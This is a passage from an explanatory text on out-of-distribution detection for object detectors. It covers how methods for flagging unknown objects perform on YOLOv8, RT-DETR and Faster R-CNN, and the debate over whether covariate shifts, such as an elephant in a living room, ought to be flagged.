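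A perfectly calibrated classifier can still be confidently wrong about an out-of-place object. In the earlier example based on Bayes' rule, a confidence of 91% in "chair" was correct on average for ordinary living rooms but wrong for every elephant. A calibration check on ordinary photographs wouldn't reveal the problem, because very few of them show elephants indoors.

### What methods for flagging unknown objects achieve

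Because confidence alone is a poor warning, researchers have developed methods to compute a separate score with each answer and flag the image as unfamiliar if the score crosses a threshold. Some methods use the class scores from before softmax, which discards their overall level. Others compare the network's features for the image with those for the training images.

Montoya and colleagues tested a range of these methods on three kinds of detector. They removed pictures containing known classes from the standard test, added new pictures, and grouped the unknown objects by their similarity to the training data. For detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, "near" objects included zebras, which resemble horses, and laptops, which resemble televisions, while "far" objects were less similar. The "farther" group was for detectors trained on driving scenes.

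The table gives results for YOLOv8 on COCO photographs. A box matches an object if their overlap is at least 0.5. For each group of objects, one row uses the detector's confidence to flag boxes and the other uses responses from inside the network. The last column is 100 minus the other two percentages.

| Unknown objects and flagging method | Got a known label | Flagged as unknown | No matching box |
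|---|---|---|---|
| Near, confidence | 32.3% | 11.0% | 56.7% |
| Near, internal responses | 24.9% | 18.8% | 56.3% |
| Far, confidence | 18.7% | 5.7% | 75.6% |
| Far, internal responses | 11.4% | 12.7% | 75.9% |
| Farther, confidence | 4.6% | 1.0% | 94.4% |
| Farther, internal responses | 0.1% | 4.8% | 95.1% |

Internal responses helped to flag boxes that would otherwise have had a known label, but had almost no effect on the last column. These methods evaluate only boxes that the detector has already drawn, so they can't recover an object that it ignored. Averaged over all three kinds of detector, they flagged about 14% of the near objects and about 3% or 9% of the farthest ones, depending on the type of method. The detector in the last two rows was trained on different pictures, so greater unfamiliarity may not be the only reason it found so few objects.

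The same methods look much better on a more common measure, which is the chance that a method rates a box from a familiar picture as more familiar than a box from an unfamiliar one. For YOLOv8 on the farthest COCO objects, one method scored 98.2% on this measure, but Montoya and colleagues report no method that flagged more than 4.8% of those objects with this detector. The 98.2% covers only the boxes that YOLOv8 drew, and it drew none around most of the objects.

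No method was best for every detector. On near COCO objects, a method that measures the distance from the training features scored 96.6% with RT-DETR but only 59.8% with Faster R-CNN. A method based on the overall level of the class scores did better with Faster R-CNN (86.5%) than with RT-DETR (68.1%). Anyone using such a method therefore has to test it with their own detector.

*Beyond Known Objects* (2026) treats a box as unknown if the confidence in every known class is low but the objectness is high. Objectness can reveal unlisted objects because it is high for any kind of object, a tendency that Dhamija and colleagues criticised in YOLO. But the method doesn't change confident predictions, so an elephant labelled "cow" with a confidence of 0.96 would keep that label.

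### Flagging a familiar object in an unfamiliar place

These results are for unseen objects. Researchers disagree about whether a method should also flag a familiar object in an unusual setting. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) distinguishes semantic shift, in which new classes appear, from covariate shift, in which the pictures change but the relation between a picture and its correct label stays the same. Its examples of covariate shift include changed backgrounds. By these definitions, an elephant is a semantic shift for the network trained only on living rooms and a covariate shift for the 2018 detector.

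Some flagging methods deliberately ignore covariate shift. *COOkeD* (2025) counts known classes with a changed appearance as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to recognise them. *Subject Information Extraction for Novelty Detection with Domain Shifts* (2025) describes a method designed to ignore backgrounds. In its example, the training pictures show the digit 0 on white, yellow and blue backgrounds, and the method should flag the digits 1 to 9 but accept a 0 on a green background.

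If a method for flagging unusual images ignored the background as intended, it would accept an elephant in a living room without a warning. That would be fine if the classifier recognised the elephant, but experiments on out-of-place objects show that it often might not. The method would avoid false alarms about harmless changes of scenery, but it would also give no warning when the new scenery causes a mistake.

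*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a system should flag covariate shifts that make its predictions unreliable. Some changes to a picture leave the task without a clear answer, even though the list of labels is the same, and it is then best to discard the prediction. An elephant in plain view in a living room doesn't make the task unclear for a person, but the system should still flag the picture if the test is whether the network's own predictions are reliable.

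Whether a method would do so depends on how the detector fails. If the room lowers the detector's confidence in "elephant" but the objectness stays high, the rule in *Beyond Known Objects* would report an unknown object. That would be wrong, since the detector has learned elephants, but it would still be a useful warning. If the room makes the detector confident in "chair", the same rule would report a chair. At the five positions where the 2018 detector drew no box around the elephant, a method that only evaluates existing boxes would have had nothing to flag.
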